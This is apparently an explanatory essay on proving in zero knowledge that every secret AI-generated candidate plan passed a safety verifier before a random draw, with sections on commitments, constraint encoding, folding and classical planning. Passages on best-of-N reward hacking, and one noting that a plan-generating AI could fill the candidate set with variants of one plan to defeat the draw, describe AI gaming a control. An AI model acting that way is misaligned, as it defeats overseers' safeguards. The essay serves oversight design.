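# Zero-knowledge proofs that secret candidate plans passed safety verification

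## Why a set of plans might be both audited and kept secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could be used with AI systems that write plans of action. Such a system may propose many plans, a program may check each one against a safety rule, and a random draw may then choose the plan that people or machines carry out. Regulators or people who live near the laboratory may want evidence that the checks and the draw took place as described, but the owner of the plans may have good reasons to keep them secret.

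Suppose a chemical company asks an AI system for ways to make a drug ingredient. The system proposes candidate plans, each listing reagents, quantities, temperatures and steps. Software checks every plan for dangers such as overheating and toxic by-products, and the company replaces any that fail until it has a candidate set of N = 1,000 plans that have all passed. The company numbers the plans from 1 to 1,000. A public source then publishes a random number in that range, and the laboratory carries out the plan with that number.

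Much of the technology this would require is already in use for a different purpose. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks and let the model design mixtures for making protein outside living cells. They report that the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds; OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the figure above 36,000. Before the robots ran the designs, software checked whether each experiment was scientifically valid and physically possible on the equipment, but not whether it could do harm. The laboratory also ran the designs in bulk rather than choosing among them at random. The 1,000-plan example adds a formal safety check and a random choice.

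### What it means for a plan to pass

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a framework for safety checks with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. For the chemical company, it would contain equations for reaction rates, heat and by-products. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that the vessel stays below 80 °C throughout. The safety verifier decides whether a plan meets the specification under the world model. The framework doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system came up with the plan.

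The framework aims for a quantitative guarantee. In the strongest case, the safety verifier proves that the plan meets the specification in every case the world model allows. In weaker cases, it may produce an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound only as computing time grows. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verification methods from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A level 8 method shows, after a finite run, how much of the space of possibilities remains unexamined. Level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 provides a proof short enough for people to read.

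All of these guarantees depend on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a perfect proof over n steps meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For a 50-step recipe and an error rate of one in a thousand per step, that probability is about 95%. So a plan can pass the strictest check and still have up to about a 5% chance of violating the specification, and applying cryptography afterwards will not lower that chance.

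The AI system can help with the checking even if nobody trusts it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) stress that mathematical proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A complete proof checker for the Metamath system takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An AI system could therefore attach a safety certificate to each plan, which is evidence, such as a logical proof, that lets the safety verifier accept the plan quickly. A false certificate would fail the check. Certificates also help with secrecy, because the company then has to prove in zero knowledge only that the short check succeeded, and can leave out the long search for the certificate.

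### Why draw at random

Even if all 1,000 plans have passed, choosing the one with the highest predicted yield can be risky because the specification may be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A formal stand-in for "harm" may track real harm well across ordinary plans but diverge from it in the unusual plans that an intensive search turns up.

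*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with an AI system that produces outputs A and B 49% of the time each and output C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because the scoring is faulty, so the worst output gets the best score. If one samples ten outputs and keeps the top scorer, C is selected about 18% of the time. With a hundred samples it is selected 87% of the time, and with a thousand, almost always. If one instead sets a pass mark of 0.6 and draws at random from the outputs that pass, C is selected only about 4% of the time. The average quality is then 0.88, which is higher than from taking the top score or from drawing at random with no pass mark (0.74).

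Those numbers are invented, but Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, looked for the effect in a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a control model proposed up to 75 movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted where each would lead. One selection rule excluded every movement with a predicted safety violation and took the highest scorer among the rest, as the chemical company would if it skipped the draw. On the same saved decisions, the number of times this rule picked a movement that actually broke a safety constraint rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

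However, across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still raised the share of runs that finished safely from 43.8% to 47.0% under a rule that weighed safety against progress. Khattar and colleagues also tried a softer rule that picked a candidate at random, with a bias towards high scores. For one type of simulator error, it cut the share of runs with a violation from 7.8% to 5.2%, but most of the benefit of selection disappeared when the draw was close to uniform. Their draw included every candidate, even those with predicted violations, so it only partly resembles a draw among plans that have passed.

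Theoretical results are similarly mixed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger, true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In a small exact model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), selection on one faulty score raised true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10, while selection on another lowered it from the start. The case for a random draw is strongest for someone who cannot tell which pattern applies and who fears a bad outcome more than they value the last few percent of yield.

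Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this kind of caution in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as those a person might plausibly take, by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of drawing from the base distribution, so picking from the top tenth has at most ten times the expected harm.

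The bound holds because restricting a distribution to a part that holds a fraction q of its probability multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. If costs are never negative, the expected cost can grow by at most the same factor. The same reasoning applies to a pass mark: if half of the AI system's proposals pass, a random draw from the passing plans has at most twice the expected cost of a random proposal. If 5 of the 1,000 plans exploit a gap in the specification, a random draw has a 0.5% chance of picking one of them, whereas the top-scoring plan might well be one of the five.

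These protections are modest. A risk of 0.5% per draw grows to 63% over 200 independent draws, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *When to use quantilization* points out that if hidden losses have a ceiling, taking the best action may be the better policy. Most importantly, the protection depends on where the plans come from. An AI system pursuing a particular outcome could fill all 1,000 places with slight variations on one plan, and the draw would then give no protection.

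### What outsiders want to know

Someone outside the company has three claims to check:

- The company fixed the candidate set before the random number appeared.
- Every plan in the set passed the safety verifier.
- The laboratory used the plan that the number picked out.

The timing matters because a company that already knows 417 will be drawn can put its favourite plan in that place and so decide the outcome. Checking every plan matters because any of the 1,000 might be drawn.

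Publishing the whole list beforehand would settle nearly all of this. Anyone could rerun the safety verifier on every plan, wait for the number and look up the plan at that position. The only remaining question would be what the laboratory physically did. But publishing the list would also reveal 1,000 recipes when the company means to use one. A recipe that is safe to carry out in a well-run laboratory can still be dangerous to publish, because a specification about heat and fumes does not cover what a malicious reader might do with the product.

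Biologists have already faced the question of whether to keep dangerous results secret. According to The Tech (2025), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and two colleagues used AI to generate alternative genetic codes for the toxin ricin, and virtually all of them passed the screening at four DNA synthesis companies. When the three brought their paper to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them against distributing it. A more common reason for secrecy is money. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the protein mixture that GPT-5 helped to improve. The researchers published their best recipes, but another company might prefer not to.

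The traditional remedy is to have an inspector sign a confidentiality agreement and check the plans. That can work, but the plans could then also leak through the inspector, and everyone else has to take the inspector's word. Opening a random sample of the plans can easily miss a bad one. If only one of the 1,000 plans is bad, a sample of 50 will include it only 5% of the time.

### Commitments, Merkle roots and zero-knowledge proofs

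The company can fix the set without showing it by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short value that determines a secret without revealing it. Say the secret is a temperature, 65 °C. The company picks a long random string, feeds the string and the number into a hash function (a public function that turns any input into a short, scrambled-looking output) and publishes the result. Later it can open the commitment by showing both inputs, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. It cannot convincingly claim that the number was 70, because it would need a second input with the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one for a good hash function. Cryptographers call this property binding, and they call the secrecy of the number hiding. Hiding depends on the random string, because without it an outsider could hash every temperature from 0 to 200 and see which one matched.

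A Merkle root condenses a thousand commitments into one value. Suppose there are four plans, with commitments c₁ to c₄. The company hashes c₁ with c₂, hashes c₃ with c₄, and then hashes the two results together to get the root. To show that c₃ is third, it supplies c₄ and the hash of the first pair, and anyone can combine these with c₃ to recompute the root. Changing any plan, or swapping two different ones, would change the root. For 1,000 plans, padded to 1,024, the tree has ten levels. With a common 32-byte hash, the root takes 32 bytes and the evidence for any one plan's position takes 320. If the company publishes the root on Monday and the random number appears on Tuesday, the company can no longer rearrange the plans to suit the number.

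The root does not show that the plans behind it are safe. The company needs a zero-knowledge proof to show that. As the prover, the company holds the secret plans and produces the proof, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the plans.

Suppose a company stores chemicals in three cabinets, and a public list names 20 pairs that must not share a cabinet. The company wants to prove that its arrangement obeys the list without revealing where anything is. It relabels the cabinets at random, commits to the label for each chemical, and lets the auditor pick one pair from the list. It then opens the two commitments for that pair, and the auditor checks that the labels differ. They repeat this many times, with a new random relabelling and new commitments in each round. If the arrangement breaks the rule anywhere, each round has at least a 1/20 chance of exposing it, so the chance that it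 goes undetected for 400 rounds is at most 0.95<sup>400</sup>, about one in 800 million.

The example has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the auditor. Here, a correct arrangement passes every round. Soundness means that the auditor accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries. In this case, that holds only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the commitments. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether the auditor could have faked a convincing record of the exchange without the prover. The auditor can do this here by picking a pair of chemicals, giving them different random labels, and filling in the other chemicals with commitments to nonsense.

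For the 1,000 plans, the statement to be proved is much larger, roughly that the safety verifier accepts every plan the root commits to. A further proof has to link the plan in use to the random number. Practical systems usually replace the rounds of questions with a single file that anyone can check.

The safety verifier is easy to confuse with the auditor, whom cryptography papers call the verifier. The safety verifier runs on the company's side, reads the plans and checks their chemistry. The auditor reads only a root and a proof, and can conclude only that a particular program accepted the hidden plans. If the specification leaves out a toxic by-product, all 1,000 plans may produce it, and the auditor will still be right to accept the proof. The world model, the safety specification and the safety verifier's program therefore have to be open to criticism even when the plans are secret,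 because an auditor who cannot read them learns only that the plans met some unknown set of rules.

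## What has to be proved about every plan in the set

Before the company can prove anything about its 1,000 secret plans, it has to state exactly what it is claiming. The claim must specify what outsiders may see and what stays secret, and it must express "this plan passed" as arithmetic that a proof system can handle.

### The statement for the whole set

Call the plans x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub>. For each plan x<sub>i</sub>, the company picks a random string r<sub>i</sub> and publishes the commitment c<sub>i</sub> = Com(x<sub>i</sub>; r<sub>i</sub>), where Com is a public commitment function. The company also holds a safety certificate w<sub>i</sub> for each plan. V stands for the safety verifier's program, with the world model and the safety specification built in. The claim is then:

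> For the public commitments c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>N</sub>, the prover knows plans x<sub>i</sub>, random strings r<sub>i</sub> and safety certificates w<sub>i</sub> such that, for every i from 1 to N, Com(x<sub>i</sub>; r<sub>i</sub>) = c<sub>i</sub> and V(x<sub>i</sub>, w<sub>i</sub>) = accept.

The same x<sub>i</sub> has to appear in both conditions. Otherwise the company could commit to 1,000 dangerous recipes and run the safety verifier on 1,000 harmless ones.

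The company must prove that it knows safe plans matching its commitments, because under some commitment schemes such plans always exist. For example, a Pedersen commitment to a number v is g<sup>v</sup>h<sup>r</sup>, where g and h are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out the exponents. For every v there is some r that gives the same result, so the commitment hides v perfectly. But every such commitment therefore matches some safe plan, even if the company made it from a dangerous one. Cryptographers therefore ask for a proof of knowledge. If a prover can convince the auditor, then an efficient procedure that could rerun the prover with fresh random challenges would recover the plans, random strings and certificates. The auditor cannot rerun the company's computer this way, so the plans stay secret.

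No published system appears to prove this statement, although its parts exist separately. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) proves that one secret software system obeys a public rule. The prover knows a system and a random string that match a public commitment and a public safety certificate. The method has no set of alternatives and no draw. Proving the statement above would require replacing the system with a plan, hiding the certificate and making the claim N times.

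*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach a proof to an action, such as approving an invoice, before carrying it out. The proof is part of a certificate of validity, which also identifies the policy, the version of the compiler that translated it, the action, and the keys and parameters for checking. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails. The action is visible in the certificate, so the chemical company would have to replace the action with the commitment c<sub>i</sub>.

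| Item | Who sees it | In the chemical example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans, N | Everyone | 1,000 |
| Commitments c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>N</sub> | Everyone | 1,000 short values, about 32 kB in total |
| World model | Everyone | Equations for reaction rates, heat and by-products |
| Safety specification | Everyone, unless it is itself dangerous | The vessel stays below 80 °C |
| Safety verifier's program, V | Everyone | The checking software, translated into constraints |
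| Proof | Everyone | One file or 1,000, depending on the method |
| Plans x<sub>i</sub> | Company only | Reagents, quantities, temperatures and steps |
| Random strings r<sub>i</sub> | Company only | One long random string per plan |
| Safety certificates w<sub>i</sub> | Company only | For instance, an upper limit on the temperature after each step |
| Intermediate results | Company only | Every temperature that V calculates along the way |

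The public items can reveal secrets even if the cryptography works perfectly. If the chemical company's specification required the vessel to stay between 61 and 63 °C, for example, competitors would learn the reaction temperature without seeing a recipe. Berrang and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a public specification or certificate may fit only one possible secret, which anyone could then reconstruct. They leave how to design specifications that avoid this as an open problem. This risk is also a good reason to keep the safety certificates secret, which they do not do.

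The length of a recipe can leak too. If V accepts recipes of up to 50 steps, the company can pad every recipe to 50 with empty steps, adding 38 to a 12-step recipe, for example. Every plan then leads to equations of the same shape, which also makes it possible to fold the plans together, as described below.

### When the specification is itself dangerous

If the specification includes a list of toxic products that no recipe may yield, and some entries are not public knowledge, publishing the list would help people who want to make those products.

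A regulator could instead write the specification S, publish a digitally signed commitment c<sub>S</sub> to it, and give the company S and the random string used in the commitment in confidence. The company must then also prove that it knows an S that opens c<sub>S</sub>, and the safety verifier's check becomes V(S, x<sub>i</sub>, w<sub>i</sub>) = accept. Because all 1,000 checks refer to the same c<sub>S</sub>, the company cannot apply a strict specification to some plans and a lax one to others. The auditor can check the regulator's signature directly, outside the zero-knowledge proof.

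Developers are working on something similar for identity documents, so that a person can prove they are over 18 without showing a state-signed document. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of zero-knowledge proofs for identity claims and mentions the European Commission's tests of such proofs for age checks. In identity checks, the signature generally has to stay hidden too, because different websites could use it to recognise the same person. The chemical company doesn't have this problem, since everyone already knows who it is.

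If the specification is hidden, the auditor has to trust that the regulator did not sign an empty list. Several independent bodies could reduce this risk by each reading S and signing the same c<sub>S</sub>. The arrangement hides the list only from the public, since the company still needs to read it to check its plans.

### Turning a safety rule into equations

Proof systems work with polynomials, which are sums of products of variables, so a compiler has to translate the safety verifier's program into polynomial constraints. Gabbay gives a compact translation for rules written in formal logic. Each rule becomes a formula that equals zero if the rule holds and is positive if it doesn't:

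- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "A and B" becomes A + B.
- "A or B" becomes A × B.
- "A holds at every step" becomes the sum of A over all the steps.

A rule might require that either the heater is off or the stirrer runs at speed 5. If h is the heater setting and m is the stirrer speed, the rule becomes h² × (m − 5)². A plan with h = 40 and m = 5 gives 1,600 × 0 = 0 and passes. With m = 3, it gives 1,600 × 4 = 6,400 and fails. A second rule that the valve must be at position 2 would add (q − 2)² to the formula, where q is the valve position.

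Two rules can be added together because neither formula can be negative. Without the squares, an error of +2 in one rule could cancel an error of −2 in the other.

Most proof systems, however, calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number p, and in that arithmetic a sum of squares can equal zero even when both rules fail. With p = 13, errors of 2 and 3 give 4 + 9 = 13, which counts as zero. One remedy, which Kothapalli and Setty describe in *NeutronNova*, is to multiply each equation by a different power of a random number before adding them, so that errors are very unlikely to cancel. Another is to limit the size of the numbers. Berrang and colleagues use a 255-bit prime but keep the relevant products below about 2<sup>74</sup>, far too small to reach the prime and wrap around. Gabbay suggests building on a proof system such as Zinc, which can work with whole numbers directly.

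Calculations with many steps need a way to link each step to the one before. Gabbay illustrates this with 2², which the prover works out from 2⁰ = 1 by doubling. The prover fills in a table with columns for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and each column after the first gives the position of the column it builds on. The constraints check that every column follows from the one it points to. A table with only the column for 2² = 4 fails, even though the result is correct, because the earlier steps are missing.

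A simulated recipe can take the same form, with one column per step and each temperature calculated from the previous one. As in Gabbay's example, a safe plan will still fail if its safety certificate has a gap.

### A toy plan with three heat settings

Suppose a plan consists of three heat settings, h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub>, whose sum may not exceed 100. Gabbay's translation gives an inequality the value 0 if it holds and 1 if it fails, and relies on the proof system to establish which. A common way to do this is to introduce the slack s, the amount by which the sum falls short of 100. The rule then becomes the equation h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub> + s = 100 and the requirement that s is not negative.

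The company can show that s is not negative by writing it in bits. Seven bits cover every number from 0 to 127:

s = b<sub>0</sub> + 2b<sub>1</sub> + 4b<sub>2</sub> + 8b<sub>3</sub> + 16b<sub>4</sub> + 32b<sub>5</sub> + 64b<sub>6</sub>

Each bit b must satisfy b² − b = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. For a plan with settings of 20, 35 and 38, the sum is 93 and the slack is 7, or 0000111 in binary, so every equation holds.

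Raising the first setting to 40 makes the sum 113, so the slack s would have to be −13. In arithmetic with remainders, −13 is the same as p − 13, which is far too large to write in seven bits. Whatever bits the company picks, 113 + s − 100 is at least 13 and its square is at least 169, so the plan fails.

The heat settings must also be broken into bits, because otherwise the company could enter a setting of −50 to make room for a much higher one elsewhere. Each of the four numbers has seven bits, so there are 28 equations for the bits, four that assemble the bits into numbers, and one for the sum, which makes 33 constraints. Leaving out even one of the bit equations could let a dangerous plan through.

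Opening the commitment can take far more constraints than checking the plan. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) describes a system for proving that a person wrote a document. Its basic version has 77,259 constraints, of which 25,153 tie the proof to a hash of the content. If opening each toy plan's commitment also took 25,153 constraints, the set of 1,000 plans would need about 25 million, of which the safety rule would account for only 33,000. Hash functions designed for use inside proofs can greatly reduce the total.

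The limit of 100 is an assumption in all this arithmetic. Gabbay stresses that a certificate of validity does not show that the specification is the right one, that the compiler is free of bugs, or that the proof system's parameters were set properly. The proposal is at an early stage, and measuring how long such proofs take to produce remains future work.

### Why the unused plans must pass too

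Proving only that the plan the laboratory uses has passed would take much less work. That one proof is enough for neighbours who care only whether the plan meets the specification, because the other 999 proofs serve to protect the draw.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 plans would fail, and the company has to prove only that the one it uses passes. It can draw plans at random until one passes, so it is choosing among 100 plans instead of the advertised 1,000. If five of those 100 exploit a gap in the specification, the chance of using one of them is 5%, compared with 0.5% if all 1,000 had passed. A company could even include one plan it favours and 999 that fail, and redrawing would always lead to the favourite.

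Redraws also let the company veto safe plans. The absence of a certificate proving that a plan passes does not prove that the plan fails. Berrang and colleagues likewise note that a negative result from their method does not mean that the system breaks the rule. So if the draw picks a safe plan that the company dislikes, the company can withhold the certificate, report a failure and draw again. It can't do this if it has to prove before the draw that all 1,000 plans pass.

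A simpler safeguard would be to ban redraws, so that the laboratory does nothing if the chosen plan fails. If 900 of the 1,000 plans fail, about nine draws in ten would lead to no action, and outsiders would soon notice. But if only 100 fail, a single draw looks normal 90% of the time, and a company with one important decision to make may draw only once. Requiring proof that every plan passed exposes even one failing plan before the random number appears, though it does not show that the plans differ from one another.

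### Three ways to cover 1,000 plans

The company can prove each plan separately, prove all of them in one batch, or combine them step by step through recursion or folding. The choice determines how the company's work, the size of the proof and the auditor's work grow with N, the number of plans.

| Method | Company's proving time | Size of the proof | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proofs | Grows in proportion to N; easy to share among computers | Grows in proportion to N | Grows in proportion to N |
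| One batched proof | Grows at least in proportion to N; memory use grows too | Fixed, or grows slowly | Fixed or grows slowly, apart from handling the commitments |
| Step-by-step folding | Grows in proportion to N; needs memory for about one plan at a time | Does not depend on N | Does not depend on N, apart from handling the commitments |

Handling 1,000 public commitments is quick, but the work grows with N. The company could avoid this work by publishing only the Merkle root and proving that the hidden commitments hash to it, but the proof would then need more constraints.

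#### Separate and batched proofs

The simplest option is a separate proof for each plan. The auditor receives 1,000 files and can save some time by checking them together. The human-authorship system does this by combining its proofs with random weights. Checking time goes mainly to pairings, which are slow operations on elliptic curves, and combining b proofs reduces the number of pairings from 3b to b + 3. The measured speed-up for ten proofs was 3.4 times, which includes other savings. A thousand proofs would need 1,003 pairings rather than 3,000, so the auditor's work would still grow with N.

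A batched proof treats all 1,000 checks as one long list of equations, called constraints. With Groth16, a widely used proof system from 2016, the proof stays the same size however long the list is, but the company's computer has to handle the whole list at once. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* puts the capacity of current Groth16 software at between 1 million and 100 million constraints. The toy set's 25 million constraints would fit, but a set whose plans need a million each would exceed that capacity, because it would have a billion in total.

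Batching can also save the company time if the checks share work. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026), a paper on proofs about calculations on encrypted numbers, reports a time of 57.7 seconds for 2,048 parts of one calculation. An earlier method took 8.5 seconds per part, or nearly five hours for all of them. Batching alone does not explain this 302-fold improvement, because the new method also uses a different commitment scheme.

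#### Recursion and folding

Recursion avoids the memory problem by handling one plan at a time. *VeriSBOM* (2026), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to lists of software components, describes this kind of calculation, in which a prover applies the same function repeatedly, each time to the previous result. For the candidate set, each step could check the next hidden plan, add one to a running count and mix that plan's commitment into a running hash. At the end, the auditor would confirm that the count is 1,000 and recompute the hash from the public commitments.

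In older forms of recursion, every step has to check the proof from the step before, which takes a lot of computation. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2021) introduced folding to avoid this. Folding merges two claims into one of the same size without proving either, and the prover produces a full proof only for the last merged claim. In Nova, this adds about 10,000 constraints to each step, less than a tenth of the overhead of the older recursive proofs used for comparison in the paper.

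Folding can be illustrated with one bit from each of two plans, b and b′, which should each satisfy b² − b = 0. The auditor picks a random number ρ, and the company combines the bits into b + ρb′. Squaring this gives b² + 2ρbb′ + ρ²b′², and the middle term mixes the two plans. Nova therefore uses a looser equation, b² − ub = e, where u starts at 1 and e starts at 0. The company commits to the mixed term T = 2bb′ − b − b′ before it learns ρ. The folded claim then has u = 1 + ρ and e = ρT, and it holds for every ρ if b and b′ are each 0 or 1.

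Suppose b = 1 but the company cheats with b′ = 3. The folded equation then holds only if T = 2 + 6ρ. The company had to choose T before it knew ρ, so at most one non-zero value of ρ makes the equation hold. With a 255-bit prime, the chance of getting that value is negligible. In practice the company obtains ρ by hashing its commitments, so the auditor does not have to be present.

The auditor can follow the folding without seeing the bits because multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two secrets. The company can still hash these commitments into a Merkle root.

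Kothapalli and colleagues measured proving times on a machine with 16 processor cores. For steps of about a million constraints, each step took around 1 microsecond per constraint to fold. The final proof, which also provides the zero knowledge, took around 24 microseconds per constraint. At those rates, 1,000 plans of this size would take about 17 minutes to fold and another 25 seconds to finish. Producing a separate final proof for each plan would take about seven hours. The folded proof would be 8 to 9 kB, compared with 8 to 9 MB for a thousand separate proofs.

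Folding has drawbacks, however. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) points out that work suited to parallel computing performs worse if a prover has to go through it step by step. This applies to the candidate set, whose 1,000 checks are independent. The paper also describes folding and recursion as generally unsuitable for problems with large inputs. For the chemical company, that would matter mainly if a single recipe, or the chemical data needed to check it, were very large.

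Two methods can recover some of the lost parallelism. Kothapalli and Setty note that different computers can prove separate stretches of a calculation and then join the results in a tree. NeutronNova can also fold many claims at once. The prover's work grows in proportion to the number of claims, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of that number, so 1,000 plans would take about 11 rounds. Combining the commitments still takes roughly one group multiplication per plan.

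*Protogalaxy* (Eagen and Gabizon, 2024), another scheme for folding many claims at once, also keeps the extra checking work per claim small, but Kothapalli and Setty calculate that its prover's time grows slightly faster than the number of claims. The version in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* is simpler, but it needs N(N − 1) pairwise products for N claims, or 999,000 for 1,000 claims, and has to space out its random weights so that the mixed terms cannot cancel real errors.

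For very small plans, folding adds more constraints than the safety check itself requires. Nova adds 10,000 constraints per step, about 300 times the 33 that the toy plan needs for its safety rule. The company could check 100 toy plans in each step instead of one, which would reduce the overhead to about 100 constraints per plan.

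## A hidden plan that reaches its goal in classical planning

The closest published work to a proof about a secret plan comes from research on automated planning. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Classical Planning Problems* (Corrêa, Büchner and Christen, 2023) describes a protocol that lets a prover convince an auditor that a planning problem has a solution without revealing it. The motivating example is a customer who wants to be sure that a seller has a plan before paying for it. This customer only needs to know that a plan exists, whereas the chemical company's neighbours want to know that one particular plan is safe.

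### What a planning task contains

A classical planning task has a set of variables, each either true or false, and a set of actions. The initial state gives the value of every variable at the start, and the goal lists the values that some of them must have at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be used, and effects, which are the values it sets. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that meets the goal.

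Corrêa and colleagues use a very small example in their slides, with two variables, x and y. At the start x is true and y is false, and the goal is to make y true. Action a<sub>1</sub> has no preconditions and makes x false. Action a<sub>2</sub> requires x to be false and makes y true. The plan is therefore a<sub>1</sub> followed by a<sub>2</sub>. For the chemical company, x could mean "the lid is open" and y "the vessel is hot". Then a<sub>1</sub> closes the lid, and a<sub>2</sub> heats the vessel, which is allowed only with the lid closed.

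The task is public and only the plan is secret, so the company would have to publish every action its recipes might use. That list would need to be broad enough not to reveal the recipes. The company would also have to divide quantities such as temperature into ranges, because the variables can only be true or false.

### Disguising the task

If the prover simply opened one step of the plan, the auditor would learn that step. The prover therefore starts by rewriting the task so that the steps look alike:

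1. It adds an idle action that changes nothing, and uses it to extend any shorter plan to exactly k steps, where k is a public limit.
2. It adds extra variables to the actions until they all have the same number of preconditions, the same number of effects and the same overlap between the two.
3. It gives the variables new names at random, and swaps true and false for a random selection of them.
4. It adds a standard opening action and a standard closing action, so that every plan starts and ends in the same way. The plan now has ℓ = k + 2 steps.

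In the lid example, a<sub>2</sub> has a precondition and a<sub>1</sub> has none. To give the two actions the same form, the prover adds a variable z that is always false and makes a<sub>1</sub> require z to be false. It then renames x, y and z as χ, υ and ζ, and reverses the meaning of y, so "close the lid" becomes "if ζ is false, make χ false" and "heat the vessel" becomes "if χ is false, make υ false".

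### What happens in each round

The prover works out the state after every step of the disguised plan. It commits separately to each part of the disguised task, each action in the plan and each state, and sends the commitments to the auditor, who then tosses a coin.

If the coin lands heads, the prover reveals the disguise and opens the disguised task, but keeps the plan sealed. The auditor applies the disguise to the public task and checks that the result matches the opened task.

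If the coin lands tails, the prover keeps the disguise secret and opens the first and last states. The auditor checks that these are the standard ones, then picks a random step m between 1 and ℓ. The prover opens the action at that step, the states before and after it, and the matching entry in the disguised list of actions. The auditor checks that the action is allowed in the earlier state and produces the later one.

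The auditor must never see both the renaming and a step that uses it, because the auditor could then translate "make υ false" back into "heat the vessel". The prover therefore needs a new random renaming and new commitments in every round, though it can reuse the padding.

### The chance of cheating

A prover with no valid plan has to cheat somewhere. If it cheats on the disguise, the auditor catches it whenever the coin lands heads. If the disguise is honest, at least one of the ℓ steps must be wrong. To find a single wrong step, the auditor has to toss tails and then pick that step, which has a probability of 1/(2ℓ). The chance that a cheating prover survives t rounds is therefore at most:

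(1 − 1/(2ℓ))<sup>t</sup>

For the lid example with k = 2, ℓ is 4 and a cheating prover passes a round with probability at most 7/8. Reducing the chance of successful cheating to less than one in a billion takes 156 rounds. For a recipe of up to 50 steps, the bound per round is 103/104, and the same confidence takes 2,145 rounds. Covering all 1,000 candidate plans this way would take more than two million rounds.

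Corrêa and colleagues aim for a much weaker guarantee. They repeat the protocol 3ℓ times, which brings the chance of successful cheating below one third, a conventional threshold in complexity theory. For the 50-step recipe, that chance would be 22%. They show that the work in each round grows only polynomially with the size of the task, but they do not report running times.

### A possible leak

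To show that the auditor learns nothing about the plan, Corrêa and colleagues describe how to fake a record of a round without knowing a plan. The faker guesses the coin toss and the step m in advance, invents one valid step between random states, and fills the other places with random actions. If the guess is wrong, the faker starts again, needing about 2ℓ attempts on average. The argument works only if nobody can tell an invented step from a real one.

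The worked example by Corrêa and colleagues suggests that the auditor can sometimes work out the hidden plan. The task has three variables, and the plan is a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>. Comparing the listed states shows that the three steps change 2, 3 and 2 variables. Renaming the variables or swapping true and false does not affect these counts. Even after padding, a<sub>1</sub> can never change more than two variables, so a step that changes three must be a<sub>2</sub>. An auditor could recover the whole plan by counting the changes at every position over many rounds. In a faked record, a<sub>2</sub> starts from a random state and would change all three variables only a quarter of the time.

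An audit can also reveal the idle action. In the lid example with k = 3, the plan needs one idle step. The states before and after it are identical, so an auditor who opens them can tell that nothing happened. This weakness affects only secrecy, since a cheating prover still faces the same chance of being caught. A general-purpose proof system would avoid it, because the prover would never open a step.

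### Why the plans have to be short

The protocol requires the limit k to be at most polynomial in the size of the task's description. Without a limit, the problem is much harder. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a planning task has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

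A short problem description can require a very long plan. With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible states, and the actions can force a plan to go through all of them, like a binary counter that advances by one at each step. A counter with 30 variables needs more than a billion steps to get from all zeros to all ones, and the prover would have to commit to every step.

A polynomial limit on plan length puts the planning problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. NP problems have efficient zero-knowledge proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs also exist for every problem in PSPACE, but the classical constructions need a prover with extremely large computing power.

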